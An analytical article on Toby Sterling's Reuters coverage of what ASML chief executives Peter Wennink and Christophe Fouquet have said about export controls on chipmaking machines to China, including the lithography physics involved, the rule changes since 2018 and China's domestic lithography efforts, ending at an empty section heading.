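# Toby Sterling's Reuters reporting on what ASML's leaders say about export controls and China

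## Which machines and rules are in dispute, and what does Toby Sterling report about them?

ASML, based in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, makes the machines that print circuits on computer chips. It dominates the market and is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Since 2018 the United States has worked to keep the better models out of China, at first by pressing the Dutch government to withhold permission to export them and later through rules of its own. Toby Sterling covers ASML for Reuters from Amsterdam. For people who don't read Dutch, Sterling's articles are a main record of what Peter Wennink, chief executive until April 2024, and his successor, Christophe Fouquet, have said about the restrictions.

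Much of the dispute turns on model numbers, which mean little without some idea of how the machines differ.

### How the machines work

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a lithography machine. The machine uses light to project the pattern for one layer of the circuit from a plate called a mask onto the film, with optics that shrink the pattern. It then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until copies of the pattern cover the wafer. Chemicals wash away part of the film, other machines etch the bare areas or deposit material on them, and the process repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre).

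How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

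The better DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture reaches about 0.93, so the smallest possible half-pitch is around 52 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines fill that gap with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines steer it with mirrors. The standard model's aperture is only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength still brings the limit down to about 10 nanometres. In practice, the half-pitch factories achieve is somewhat larger than these limits.

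A chipmaker without EUV can still print features smaller than the immersion limit by multipatterning, which splits one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. If each pass spoiled 2% of the chips (an invented figure), ten extra passes would spoil about 18%. Alignment is also critical because the passes must interlock. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade publication, gives the alignment error of ASML's NXT:1980Di immersion machine as 1.6 nanometres at most. The newer immersion models that governments treat more strictly use the same wavelength and aperture. They differ mainly in aligning more precisely and running faster, which makes multipatterning more economical.

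In *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (September 2024), Sterling traced the interest in ASML's mid-range machines to Chinese firms' success with multipatterning, and named SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Two days earlier, Fouquet had said that the method would work, with ever-worse yields (the share of chips that function), but would not make economic sense. In May 2026 Sterling wrote that ASML's most advanced tools are "essential" for AI chips, which is true if the chips are leading-edge and made in quantity at a competitive cost. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes ASML as the sole provider of the EUV machines that print such chips for firms like Nvidia. Multipatterning on immersion DUV machines is an expensive alternative to EUV, which is why Washington turned its attention from EUV to immersion machines.

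### The controls from 2018 to 2024

The dispute began over a single $150 million EUV machine. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML the export licence it needed to sell the machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the customer, but Nikkei and others have identified it as SMIC. The fullest account of what followed is the Reuters investigation *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 6 January 2020).

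By their account, US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, they could require a US licence for many foreign-made high-tech goods if American components made up more than 25% of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, but one person familiar with the audit said it came in under the threshold, so officials had to persuade the Dutch government instead. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

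The licence had expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch government would normally consider a renewal within the next eight weeks, a period that included Rutte's visit, but it did not grant one. The reporters concluded that the pressure "appears to have worked", and the evidence supports little more than that. A public Dutch database records the expiry, but the account of the lobbying relies largely on unnamed officials, and the Dutch government would not discuss the case.

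The Netherlands once licensed an EUV machine for export to China, though later coverage can suggest otherwise. ASML never shipped it. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) dates the restriction to 2019. In June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Gore-Langton reported ASML's denial in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

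After 2019 ASML could still sell China its whole DUV range, and it expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020. In October 2022 the US restricted its own toolmakers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and it lobbied allies to do the same. On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would control exports of the "most advanced" immersion machines. It gave ASML no exact definition, so the company interpreted this as the NXT:2000i and all later models. The regulations of 30 June confirmed this interpretation, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), and took effect on 1 September.

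From that day ASML needed a Dutch licence for the NXT:2000i and later models. It needed none for its older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, or for any of its dry DUV machines. The initial loss was limited. In January ASML had described its China business as mostly aimed at mature chips, and the Dutch government licensed deliveries of the newer models until the end of the year. From January 2024, according to TMTPost's *ASML*, the company expected to get essentially no more such licences. The cut-off came a little early for some buyers. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on New Year's Day, disclosed that the government had withdrawn part of a 2023 licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

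Meanwhile the US had moved to restrict the older immersion models. Karen Freifeld, with Sterling, described the plan in a June 2023 Reuters article that TechCentral republished. The new rule would cover about six Chinese factories and let Washington restrict foreign equipment bound for them if it contained even a small percentage of US parts. This would remove the obstacle the US met in 2019, when the EUV machine's US content was below the 25% threshold. Their source expected the rule as early as late July. The US issued it, substantially as described, on 17 October, and it took effect 30 days later. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) likewise said the rule covered a limited number of advanced factories.

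Wennink told analysts that the 1980 model was now off limits for "a handful" of factories, and that most Chinese customers could still buy it with no licence at all. ASML was still shipping machines for what Wennink called "mature and mid-critical nodes", as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported from the same earnings call. (A node is a generation of chip technology.)

As a result, a Chinese factory on the American list needed approval from The Hague to buy an NXT:2000i and from Washington to buy an NXT:1980i, an older ASML machine. Sterling reported that ASML struggled to keep up with the two sets of requirements and that members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of Dutch sovereignty. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was also urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms already owned. Without servicing,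 which means maintenance, spare parts and software updates, a lithography machine does not stay productive for long.

The two governments resolved the overlap in September 2024. The US revised its export rules on the 5th, the Dutch published a matching requirement on the 6th, and from the 7th ASML applied to The Hague for licenses to export the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the clause of the US regulations that allowed this change. Under that clause, US controls cover such machines when they are bound for advanced chipmaking, however small their share of US parts, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government added both models to its list, so the US requirement no longer applied to them.

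ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its earnings, but on paper the licence requirement had widened. The US rule had covered a few factories, while the Dutch rule covered specific models, so every immersion machine ASML made now needed a Dutch licence. Dry DUV machines did not. ASML could still sell the 1970i and 1980i to Chinese buyers with a licence, but in practice it could not sell them the NXT:2000i, later models or EUV machines. AFP's *Dutch chip giant ASML forecasts Trump tariffs won’t have a ‘material impact’* (2024) reports that Washington announced restrictions on 140 more companies on 2 December 2024, including leading Chinese chip firms, and that ASML left its forecasts unchanged. In April 2026, van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026) still described the company's immersion exports as only partly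 curbed.

### What Sterling writes, and what it can show

Sterling has covered ASML since at least the January 2020 investigation, as part of a wider Dutch and Belgian beat that has included coronavirus at mink farms, the trial of a doctor over euthanasia, and a museum's lost astrolabe. The ASML articles differ a good deal in how directly they report what the chief executive said, though a quotation can look the same in all of them.

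The most direct source is an interview Sterling conducted with Fouquet on 20 May 2026, on the sidelines of a technology event in Antwerp. Sterling called it a "rare interview". Most of the article concerns tight chip supply, Elon Musk's plans for a giant chip plant and European regulation, and export controls come up only near the end. The interview is good evidence of what Fouquet was willing to say in public. It is much weaker evidence that his predictions are right, since ASML earns money from the sales in question, and it can't show what the company tells governments in private.

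Other items pass on remarks made elsewhere. On 13 December 2022 Wennink criticised the American push in an interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad, and Reuters ran a short English item the same day. Sterling wrote the item, as its credit "Reporting by Toby Sterling" indicates, but NRC conducted the interview. In one brief version, Sterling quotes Wennink as saying only that "ASML has already sacrificed". A longer version, Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022), includes the first half of the sentence too, in which Wennink wonders what more the Americans expect. The brief version also omits the argument that US firms may sell China chips made on EUV machines, while ASML may not sell China the machines. Van Gerven reports that argument from the same interview in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*.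 *ASML CEO says US pressure for export restrictions will continue* (Sterling, 2024), published on 22 October, gives even less detail, paraphrasing in two sentences what Fouquet had told a Bloomberg conference in London. Such items establish that the chief executive took a position on a given day, but readers need the original for his reasoning or exact tone.

Sterling's reports on laws and rules are most useful as sources on the rules themselves. On 3 April 2026, Sterling set out the terms of the MATCH Act, a bill US lawmakers had proposed to tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, and noted that ASML declined to comment, which indicates neither agreement nor opposition. In the September 2024 article on licensing, ASML's response to the change itself likewise addressed only earnings.

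Articles with shared bylines include more reporting, often from Washington, but readers cannot tell which reporter obtained what. Freifeld's June 2023 article relied on a person who was not authorised to speak, and both the Dutch government and ASML declined to comment, so it is evidence about American plans but contains almost nothing about ASML's view. Sterling and Vifflin's article of 22 April 2026 drew on public remarks Fouquet made to investors at the annual general meeting in Veldhoven. The audience matters because a chief executive talking to shareholders has reason to dwell on growth and sound calm about risks.

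Misattribution is most likely in analysis articles. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (28 July 2026) examines a Chinese attempt to build immersion machines. Its judgements come mainly from outsiders: analysts at JPMorgan and Swissquote, and Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center. ASML contributed a revenue forecast. Van der Lugt, not Sterling or ASML, said that the controls had created a business case for Chinese lithography. At one point Sterling does argue in the article's own voice that Chinese chipmakers may accept a weaker domestic machine if the US could later block the sale or servicing of a foreign one. That argument is about buyers' behaviour and doesn't show whether Sterling thinks the controls are wise.

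## What have Wennink and Fouquet said about the controls?

Both men have opposed wider controls, for somewhat different reasons. Wennink complained that ASML bore more of the burden than American toolmakers, and he warned that China would build whatever it could not buy. Fouquet repeated that warning but put less emphasis on the comparison with American toolmakers, and he publicly questioned whether the newer restrictions have much to do with security. By 2026 he was also arguing for a "generation gap", under which ASML would sell China machines some generations behind its best. Sterling reported many of these remarks but got only one set of them in an interview, in Antwerp in May 2026.

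### Wennink, 2021 to 2024

Wennink was already arguing against export controls when ASML could still sell China everything except EUV. In April 2021 he told an online industry event that "export controls are not the right way to manage your economic risks". Bloomberg's *US-China tech war* also reported his estimate that $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 US jobs would be lost if American chip business with China stopped completely. He credited those figures to the Commerce Department.

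The same month, Wennink told POLITICO that export controls would push China towards self-sufficiency. He said that "in 15 years' time they'll be able to do it all by themselves", and that European suppliers would lose the market. He wanted Europe to be tough on intellectual property and fair trade instead, and to leave exports of high-end technology open (Cerulus, 2021, *Chipmaker CEO says Washington’s anti-China tech blockade is a bad idea*). ASML's high-end technology was EUV, so he seems to have opposed even the restriction on EUV exports.

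By December 2022 Washington was pressing the Dutch for new limits, and Wennink sounded more aggrieved in the NRC interview. Translations of his best-known line differ. Sterling has "ASML has already sacrificed", and Bloomberg's *ASML’s CEO pushes back on further export restrictions to China* has "has already surrendered". An ASML spokesperson confirmed the comments to Bloomberg, so the substance is reliable.

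Wennink told NRC that China accounted for 15% of ASML's sales, compared with more than 25% at American makers of chip equipment. He thought the EUV ban had helped those companies. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely on multipatterning, which needs a lot of advanced etching and deposition equipment. Van Gerven reports Wennink as saying that most of this equipment comes from US firms.

He was more deferential about security. A Slashdot post by hackingbear, *Dutch Chip Equipment Maker ASML's CEO Pushes Back Against US Export Rules*, quotes him as saying, "What constitutes national security is for Americans to determine." But he said purely military chips usually use technology ten or fifteen years old, and ASML could still sell China the machines to make them. AI needed chips made with EUV, he said, and American companies were selling those chips to Chinese customers anyway.

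Bloomberg interviewed Wennink at ASML's headquarters on 25 January 2023, and The Edge Malaysia republished the article. In it, Wennink gave his plainest warning about Chinese machines: "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves." He said this would take time, but that the laws of physics are the same in China. Sterling reported a milder version from an ASML annual meeting, apparently the one in April 2023. Wennink called it "logical" for China to develop equipment it could not buy, and said he wasn't worried that any rival was close to a competing top-end product, which fits what he had told Bloomberg about timing.

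In September 2023, days after the Dutch licence requirement took effect, Wennink told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that trying to isolate China completely was "hopeless". "You force them to become very innovative," he said, in the translation in Asia Financial's *Threat of More Chip Curbs Spurs Warnings on China Innovation*. As evidence, he cited electric cars, with which Chinese firms had just shocked the German industry at a motor show. The comparison is loose, since many companies already knew how to build cars, while only ASML has ever sold an EUV machine.

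Wennink spoke most freely after leaving office, when he no longer represented ASML. In July 2024 he told the Dutch radio station BNR that the chip dispute was based on "ideology" rather than facts or numbers, and that it could last decades. Sterling (2024) reported the interview in English for Reuters in *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue*. Wennink said he had lobbied to keep restrictions from becoming "too tight", and had also complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt China wasn't respecting ASML's intellectual property. He suspected that some people in Washington considered him a friend of China.

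### Fouquet since 2024

That same week, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt published an interview with Fouquet, which Lim (2024) summarised for Fortune in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*. Fouquet argued that the world needs China's older kinds of chips, because margins on them are slim and other manufacturers are reluctant to expand. "There is no point in stopping someone from producing something you need," he said. He qualified his objection by saying it was unacceptable to make manufacturing harder for China without building alternatives elsewhere.

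At a Citi conference in New York on 4 September 2024, Fouquet went further than Wennink had in office. He said the US campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time and the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make. But he also said that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese advances. He expected more pressure and more push-back, and hoped for an "equilibrium" that would give business some stability. Sterling reported the remarks, and TechCentral carried the article in full.

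Fouquet repeated the forecast at Bloomberg's London conference on 22 October. Sterling's short item on the event leaves out most of Fouquet's reasoning. Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024) quotes him asking what was right for the Netherlands and for Europe. In a longer Reuters text, quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *ASML CEO's remarks show growing concerns over US curbs on chip trade*, he described two debates, one over whether the controls were "really about national security" and the other over whether they helped or hurt the countries imposing them. He added that many American companies had begun to ask the second question too. Van Gerven's *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* (2024) notes that Fouquet welcomed "a more rational discussion".

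In December 2024, Fouquet told NRC that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. "That really has an effect," he said, as zhangxinyue (2024) reported in *ASML CEO Says China Lags 10 to 15 Years Behind in Chipmaking* for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Three months later, Fouquet told the Economist that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants". In *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, van Gerven (2025) judged him more outspoken than Wennink, which is fair if the comparison covers only their time in office.

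Fouquet gave two interviews in May 2026, after US lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act. On May 5, in Beverly Hills, he told the American technology news site TechCrunch that ASML should follow the example of the chip designer Nvidia, which he said sells China products "a few generations back". On May 20, in Antwerp, he asked for more consistent export rules and told Sterling that tighter limits would speed up China's work on rival tools. He compared China to a person in a desert who learns that no more food is coming, and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same prediction about the MATCH Act in October 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

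These remarks contain four arguments: that the controls are unfair to ASML, that they are commercially motivated, that the machines in question are old, and that China will replace what it cannot buy. The arguments rest on different premises, and later events have supported some more than others.

### Fairness and motive

The fairness argument was mainly Wennink's. It assumes that the controls hit ASML while sparing American toolmakers, and that the Americans gained as a result. The first assumption was largely right from 2019 until October 2022. Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* points out that US companies could still sell China their most advanced etching tools after the Dutch had stopped EUV exports. But when Wennink complained to NRC in December 2022 about American chips reaching Chinese customers, his complaint was already partly out of date,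 because Washington had restricted its own toolmakers and the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China two months earlier.

A low Chinese share of sales can be a sign of what ASML lost, but it can't show what the Americans gained. Suppose, with invented figures, that ASML sold €15 of equipment in China and €85 elsewhere, and that €40 of the €85 was EUV machines that China could not buy. China's share of total sales would be 15%, but its share of the sales of equipment it could buy would be 15 out of 60, or 25%. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research don't sell lithography machines, so they did not take ASML's orders. Any gain had to come through multipatterning, as Wennink said, and he put no number on it. The contrast in revenue also soon faded, with China making up a quarter of ASML's sales in 2023, by Lim's account, which may be why Fouquet has made little use of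 it.

Fouquet instead questioned the motive. "Economically motivated" could mean that Washington wants to help American toolmakers, or that it wants to hold back Chinese industry as an economic rival. The first reading is hard to reconcile with his remark in London that American companies were asking whether the controls hurt them. The second is more plausible, and close to what Wennink had told NRC, that the Americans intended to hit Chinese manufacturing. Even so, Fouquet's public argument was an inference. He saw little security value in restricting older machines, so he concluded that there must be another reason. But a government could restrict them on security grounds and be wrong about the benefit. Wennink's word, "ideology", differs from an economic motive because people acting on ideology may accept commercial losses.

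### How old are the machines, and how many generations is that?

Wennink argued that military chips are old, so controls on new technology mostly don't affect them. Fouquet applies the age argument to machines instead, and in both May interviews he dated the technology that ASML sells to China to 2015. But if weapons use chip technology that is ten or fifteen years old, as Wennink said, then a 2015 machine's age does not make it harmless.

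A machine's age is also a poor guide to what it can make, because both old and new immersion models can make finer features with multipatterning. Fouquet's argument holds only if a Chinese factory using the older model falls far enough behind to satisfy Washington.

Published accounts conflict on how large Fouquet says the technology gap is. In Sterling's paraphrase from Antwerp, the 2015 technology is "eight generations of chip technology ago". Fifteen days earlier, TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* had quoted him as saying that "Nvidia is working with roughly an eight-generation gap" and that ASML was "looking at two or three".

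Taken literally, the TechCrunch version undermines Fouquet's argument. If Nvidia held back eight generations and ASML only two or three, following Nvidia's example would mean selling China even older machines. The numbers also don't fit Nvidia well, since Washington agreed in December 2025 to let it sell China the H200, which is one or two generations behind its newest chip. Most likely the numbers are reversed, with ASML at eight and Nvidia at two or three, and either Fouquet misspoke or TechCrunch altered his meaning when it edited the interview for length and clarity. The Antwerp figure supports that reading but doesn't settle it, because the figures in the two interviews may measure different things.

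"Eight" is not a standard count either. The main process names of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, went from 16 nanometres in 2015 to 10, 7, 5, 3 and then 2. That is five steps, so reaching eight means counting intermediate versions. Counting ASML's immersion machines gives only three, because the NXT:1980Di, presumably the machine Fouquet had in mind, is three models behind the NXT:2100i.

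The effect of the generation gap proposal depends on whether the gap is counted in machine models or chip generations. A ban on specific machines leaves China further behind each time ASML improves its range, whereas a fixed gap would make the oldest banned model legal to sell whenever a new one came out. A gap of three immersion models would leave the line roughly where it is now, at the 1980i. A gap of two or three chip generations could let ASML sell China considerably better machines, perhaps even some EUV models, since chipmakers have used EUV for several generations. Fouquet told TechCrunch there was "room for rationalization", which suggests he wants some loosening, but he did not specify a unit for the gap or name a model.

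### Will China build what it cannot buy?

The only argument that both Wennink and Fouquet have made consistently is that export controls push China to develop its own chipmaking machines. They say Chinese chipmakers prefer foreign machines while they can get them, because they have to compete with foreign rivals. If governments cut off the supply, the chipmakers and the Chinese state put more money and people into domestic machines. Given enough time, the effort succeeds and ASML loses the market permanently.

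It is hard to say how much the controls changed, because Wennink forecast 15 years but gave no matching forecast for a China without them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a Chinese industrial roadmap of September 2015 already set targets for replacing imported chipmaking equipment. Washington's first major chip controls of this period came in 2018, so they can't have started the drive for substitution, though they may well have sped it up.

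Fouquet applies the argument more narrowly than Wennink, who in 2021 applied it to high-end technology in general. Fouquet applies it to tighter limits on DUV but treats EUV differently. He told TechCrunch that the facts pointed to "very little, if any, progress" on EUV in China, after years without access to a machine. He also endorsed some limits when he called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "totally right" to argue that companies should sell globally while keeping the newest technology closer to home. Wennink never went as far in these interviews. He let the Americans define their own security, complied with the EUV ban and called it a sacrifice, and later said he had worked to stop controls becoming too tight.

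Fouquet's narrower version is easier to defend. A denied customer will try to replace both kinds of machine, but should succeed sooner with DUV because it is older and better understood. By that reasoning, the age of the DUV machines is a reason to keep selling them, since a 2015 design is a more realistic target for Chinese engineers than an EUV system.

### Do the arguments fit together?

Fouquet has also said that DUV machines cannot make the most advanced chips economically, as in his September 2024 remark on multipatterning. That December he told NRC that even the best DUV tools would not let SMIC match TSMC at a reasonable cost. If so, it may seem odd that losing those machines would hurt China enough to start a national effort to replace them.

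Most of the damage from a full DUV ban would fall on the production of older kinds of chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. DUV machines are the economical way to make them. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that, according to Fouquet, much of ASML's business in China was in this mature technology. A full ban would threaten the expansion of the Chinese factories that make these chips and, if it covered servicing, the factories already running. China would then have a strong reason to build its own DUV machines, even if it had no hope of making a leading AI chip on them. The desert comparison fits a total cut-off much better than the present licensing system, under which Chinese firms can still buy many of the machines.

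It also means that a DUV ban would do a lot of harm outside the area where Washington's security concern is strongest. This is Fouquet's best reason for asking whether the policy is about security at all. But his case depends on "uneconomic" meaning roughly "not worth worrying about", which it does not. The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. If multipatterning raised the cost of a wafer by half and cut the yield from 80% to 40%, each working chip would cost three times as much. (These figures are also invented.) A government that wants chips for AI or weapons and cannot buy them might pay that price, even if a company selling phones abroad might not. SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei for several years without EUV, as zhangxinyue notes.

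Fouquet's remarks at the Citi conference are in tension for a similar reason. If existing controls are slowing China down, controls can work, which Wennink had doubted in 2021. Fouquet can still hold that the useful controls are already in place and that each further restriction adds less security and has greater drawbacks. That position is coherent, but it requires estimating how much more a DUV ban would delay China and how much sooner China would have its own machines. Fouquet has not given either estimate in public.

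## Have export controls sped up China's own lithography?

The warning from Wennink and Fouquet combines three claims: that controls give China more reason to build its own machines, that those machines therefore arrive sooner than they otherwise would have, and that the resulting loss of ASML's Chinese market and of Western leverage outweighs the delay that controls impose on Chinese chipmaking. The evidence for the first claim is good, but it doesn't establish the other two, because a chipmaker that badly wants a domestic machine may still wait twenty years for one that works.

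### The Aishengna machines

On Monday 27 July 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company on Tuesday as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, and Sterling published an analysis the same day. He repeats The Information's figures of five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for sale to major Chinese chipmakers. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025.

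ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days over a plan for 25 machines, erasing more than €60 billion of market value. Sterling puts ASML's expected 2026 revenue from China at about €9 billion, so the loss equals more than six years of Chinese revenue at that rate. Lost immersion sales in China can hardly account for all of it. Some investors may have feared a rival that would one day sell abroad, and others may have sold because the stock was still up about 50% for the year. Either way, the fall is poor evidence of how well the machines work.

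JPMorgan analysts argued that the damage to ASML would be limited even in the medium term, though they saw a long-term risk to its Chinese revenue. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote said a Chinese competitor that broke ASML's hold on DUV could be a "nightmare scenario". Van der Lugt thought the controls had backfired by creating a business case for Chinese lithography. She told Sterling that "for Chinese customers it may be this or nothing", and that Chinese firms already doubted they could rely on Dutch technology.

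JPMorgan was estimating ASML's earnings over the next few years, while van der Lugt was explaining why anyone would buy a worse machine, so both can be right even though they seem to disagree. Neither said when China would have built such a machine without the controls.

Five machines are about 4% of ASML's 2025 immersion shipments, and 20 are about 15%. The second figure looks like the start of serious competition, though the share changes with the comparison. Kotasthane (2026) reports in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* that ASML plans to expand its DUV capacity by 30% in each of the next two years. If ASML ships 30% more immersion machines in 2027 than in 2025, Aishengna's 20 would equal about 12% of ASML's shipments. Those 20 are a larger share of Chinese demand alone, about 21% of the 95 DUV systems that China imported in 2025, according to a count cited in TrendForce's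 *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

All these ratios compare numbers of machines, but a factory's output of working chips also depends on how many wafers each machine exposes per hour, how much of the time it runs, and what share of the chips work (the yield). Suppose, using invented figures, that an Aishengna machine exposes half as many wafers per hour as ASML's and runs 70% of the time instead of 90%. Twenty of them would then expose as many wafers as about eight ASML machines, or 6% of ASML's 2025 shipments, before accounting for any difference in yield.

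Buying more machines doesn't help if they align too poorly for a critical layer. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* notes that older chips tolerate modest alignment errors, but advanced chips made without EUV don't. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the alignment error of ASML's NXT:1980i as 2.5 nanometres when different machines print the layers. Chinese factories already full of ASML equipment would need Aishengna's machines to align with it about that closely, or would have to use them only for less demanding layers.

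### Prototypes and production

Aishengna is somewhere between the two. The fullest account is the Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), published in The Straits Times. Its anonymous source said that China had begun "mass-producing" the machines, though at only five a year. The source expected further testing and said the machine was far from matching ASML's. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five systems. They were entering validation, in which a chipmaker tests a machine before using it in production. The target was 28-nanometre chips, a generation that leading manufacturers introduced around 2011.

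CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that Chinese firms and local governments have reasons to exaggerate such advances, because good news wins recognition and funding from Beijing. That warning applies less directly here, because Aishengna has no website and has announced nothing, and the story came from leaks. But the secrecy also leaves outsiders with no performance figures to check.

Corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. According to the Reuters source, it has since absorbed teams from two other lithography companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, began testing a DUV prototype in 2025.

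This makes it easy to count the same effort twice. Less than two weeks before the Aishengna news, Kotasthane listed SMEE and SiCarrier as separate programmes. SMEE had delivered early immersion systems for 28-nanometre chips, and SiCarrier was testing one at SMIC. Kotasthane judged both to be at the prototype stage, roughly where ASML was in the early 2010s. At least some of that work now seems to belong to Aishengna.

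SMEE has machines in regular production, but they are older types. The company was founded in 2002, and until 2023 its best machine for printing chips was suited to the 90-nanometre generation. It is strongest in i-line machines, which use longer-wavelength light than DUV, but CSIS puts its share of the world market for them at only 4%. In November 2026 SMEE said that its dry machines had helped Chinese factories make more than 10 million wafers. If that claim is roughly right, the most established part of Chinese lithography competes with machines that ASML is still allowed to sell to China without a Dutch licence.

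China's own EUV machines are much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, and TrendForce (2025) said it was reverse-engineered from older ASML machines. In July 2026 Reuters still put it years from production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, published after the Aishengna news, describes it as a prototype "with no chips". Kotasthane notes that ASML needed thirteen years to get from a working EUV prototype to a commercial product. At that pace China would have one in 2038. China could be faster, since it knows the method works, or slower, since it can't buy from most of ASML's suppliers. The prototype report was five months old when Fouquet dismissed China's progress on EUV in May 2026, so he either doubted the report or gave it little weight.

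Even with a good immersion machine, China would still depend on foreign suppliers. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive film used in immersion lithography. The article's headline gives 2038 as the date for the first viable domestic machine for 7-nanometre chips.

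### More incentive, but more speed?

Wennink and Fouquet are right about incentives, and Gregory Allen, one of the more thorough defenders of controls, agrees with them. His CSIS paper on allied export controls describes how Chinese policy changed after April 2018, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. Beijing told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 staff at the company and its suppliers. YMTC faced no significant US controls at the time but acted because it feared future ones.

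Aishengna fits this pattern, as it was founded in August 2023, between the publication of the Dutch rules on immersion machines and when they took effect. The date alone proves little, though, because China had been planning domestic lithography for years. A 2006 national science plan already included the goal of self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

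If Aishengna's machines are the first to meet the immersion goal, China met it more than a year late. The controls may still have sped China up, since official targets are often optimistic and China might have been even later without them. But anyone who says they did has to explain why the machines arrived after the date China had chosen when it could still buy freely.

Outside forecasts don't show an obvious acceleration either. In December 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University predicted in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Fang (2025) reported in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* that in July 2025 CSET found little Chinese progress in lithography over the previous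 five years, despite state support. Wennink's 2021 forecast that China would manage everything by itself in 15 years runs to 2036, so he and CSET could both turn out to be right.

Export controls send customers to Chinese toolmakers, but they can also slow those companies down by cutting off foreign parts and expertise. According to Allen, foreign firms could generally sell critical components and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers until October 2022. The early controls therefore increased China's desire for its own machines without making them harder to build, as the later controls did. Allen also found that research spending at eight listed Chinese equipment companies grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

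Allen calls this reading plausible but not proven. The spending figures are especially weak evidence about lithography because they leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish such data. Stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, since Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules and bought extra foreign machines, which may have reduced their need for domestic ones for a while.

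Comparisons with other industries suggest that difficulty is the main reason China lags in lithography. China came to dominate solar-cell equipment and built a strong electric-car industry without US export controls to spur it. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese chip-tool makers as strong in etching and deposition but stuck in lithography, although the US has restricted all three. These comparisons show that China often builds industries around products it could have kept buying, but, as Allen acknowledges, they can't show what would have happened in lithography without controls.

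### The case for a complete ban

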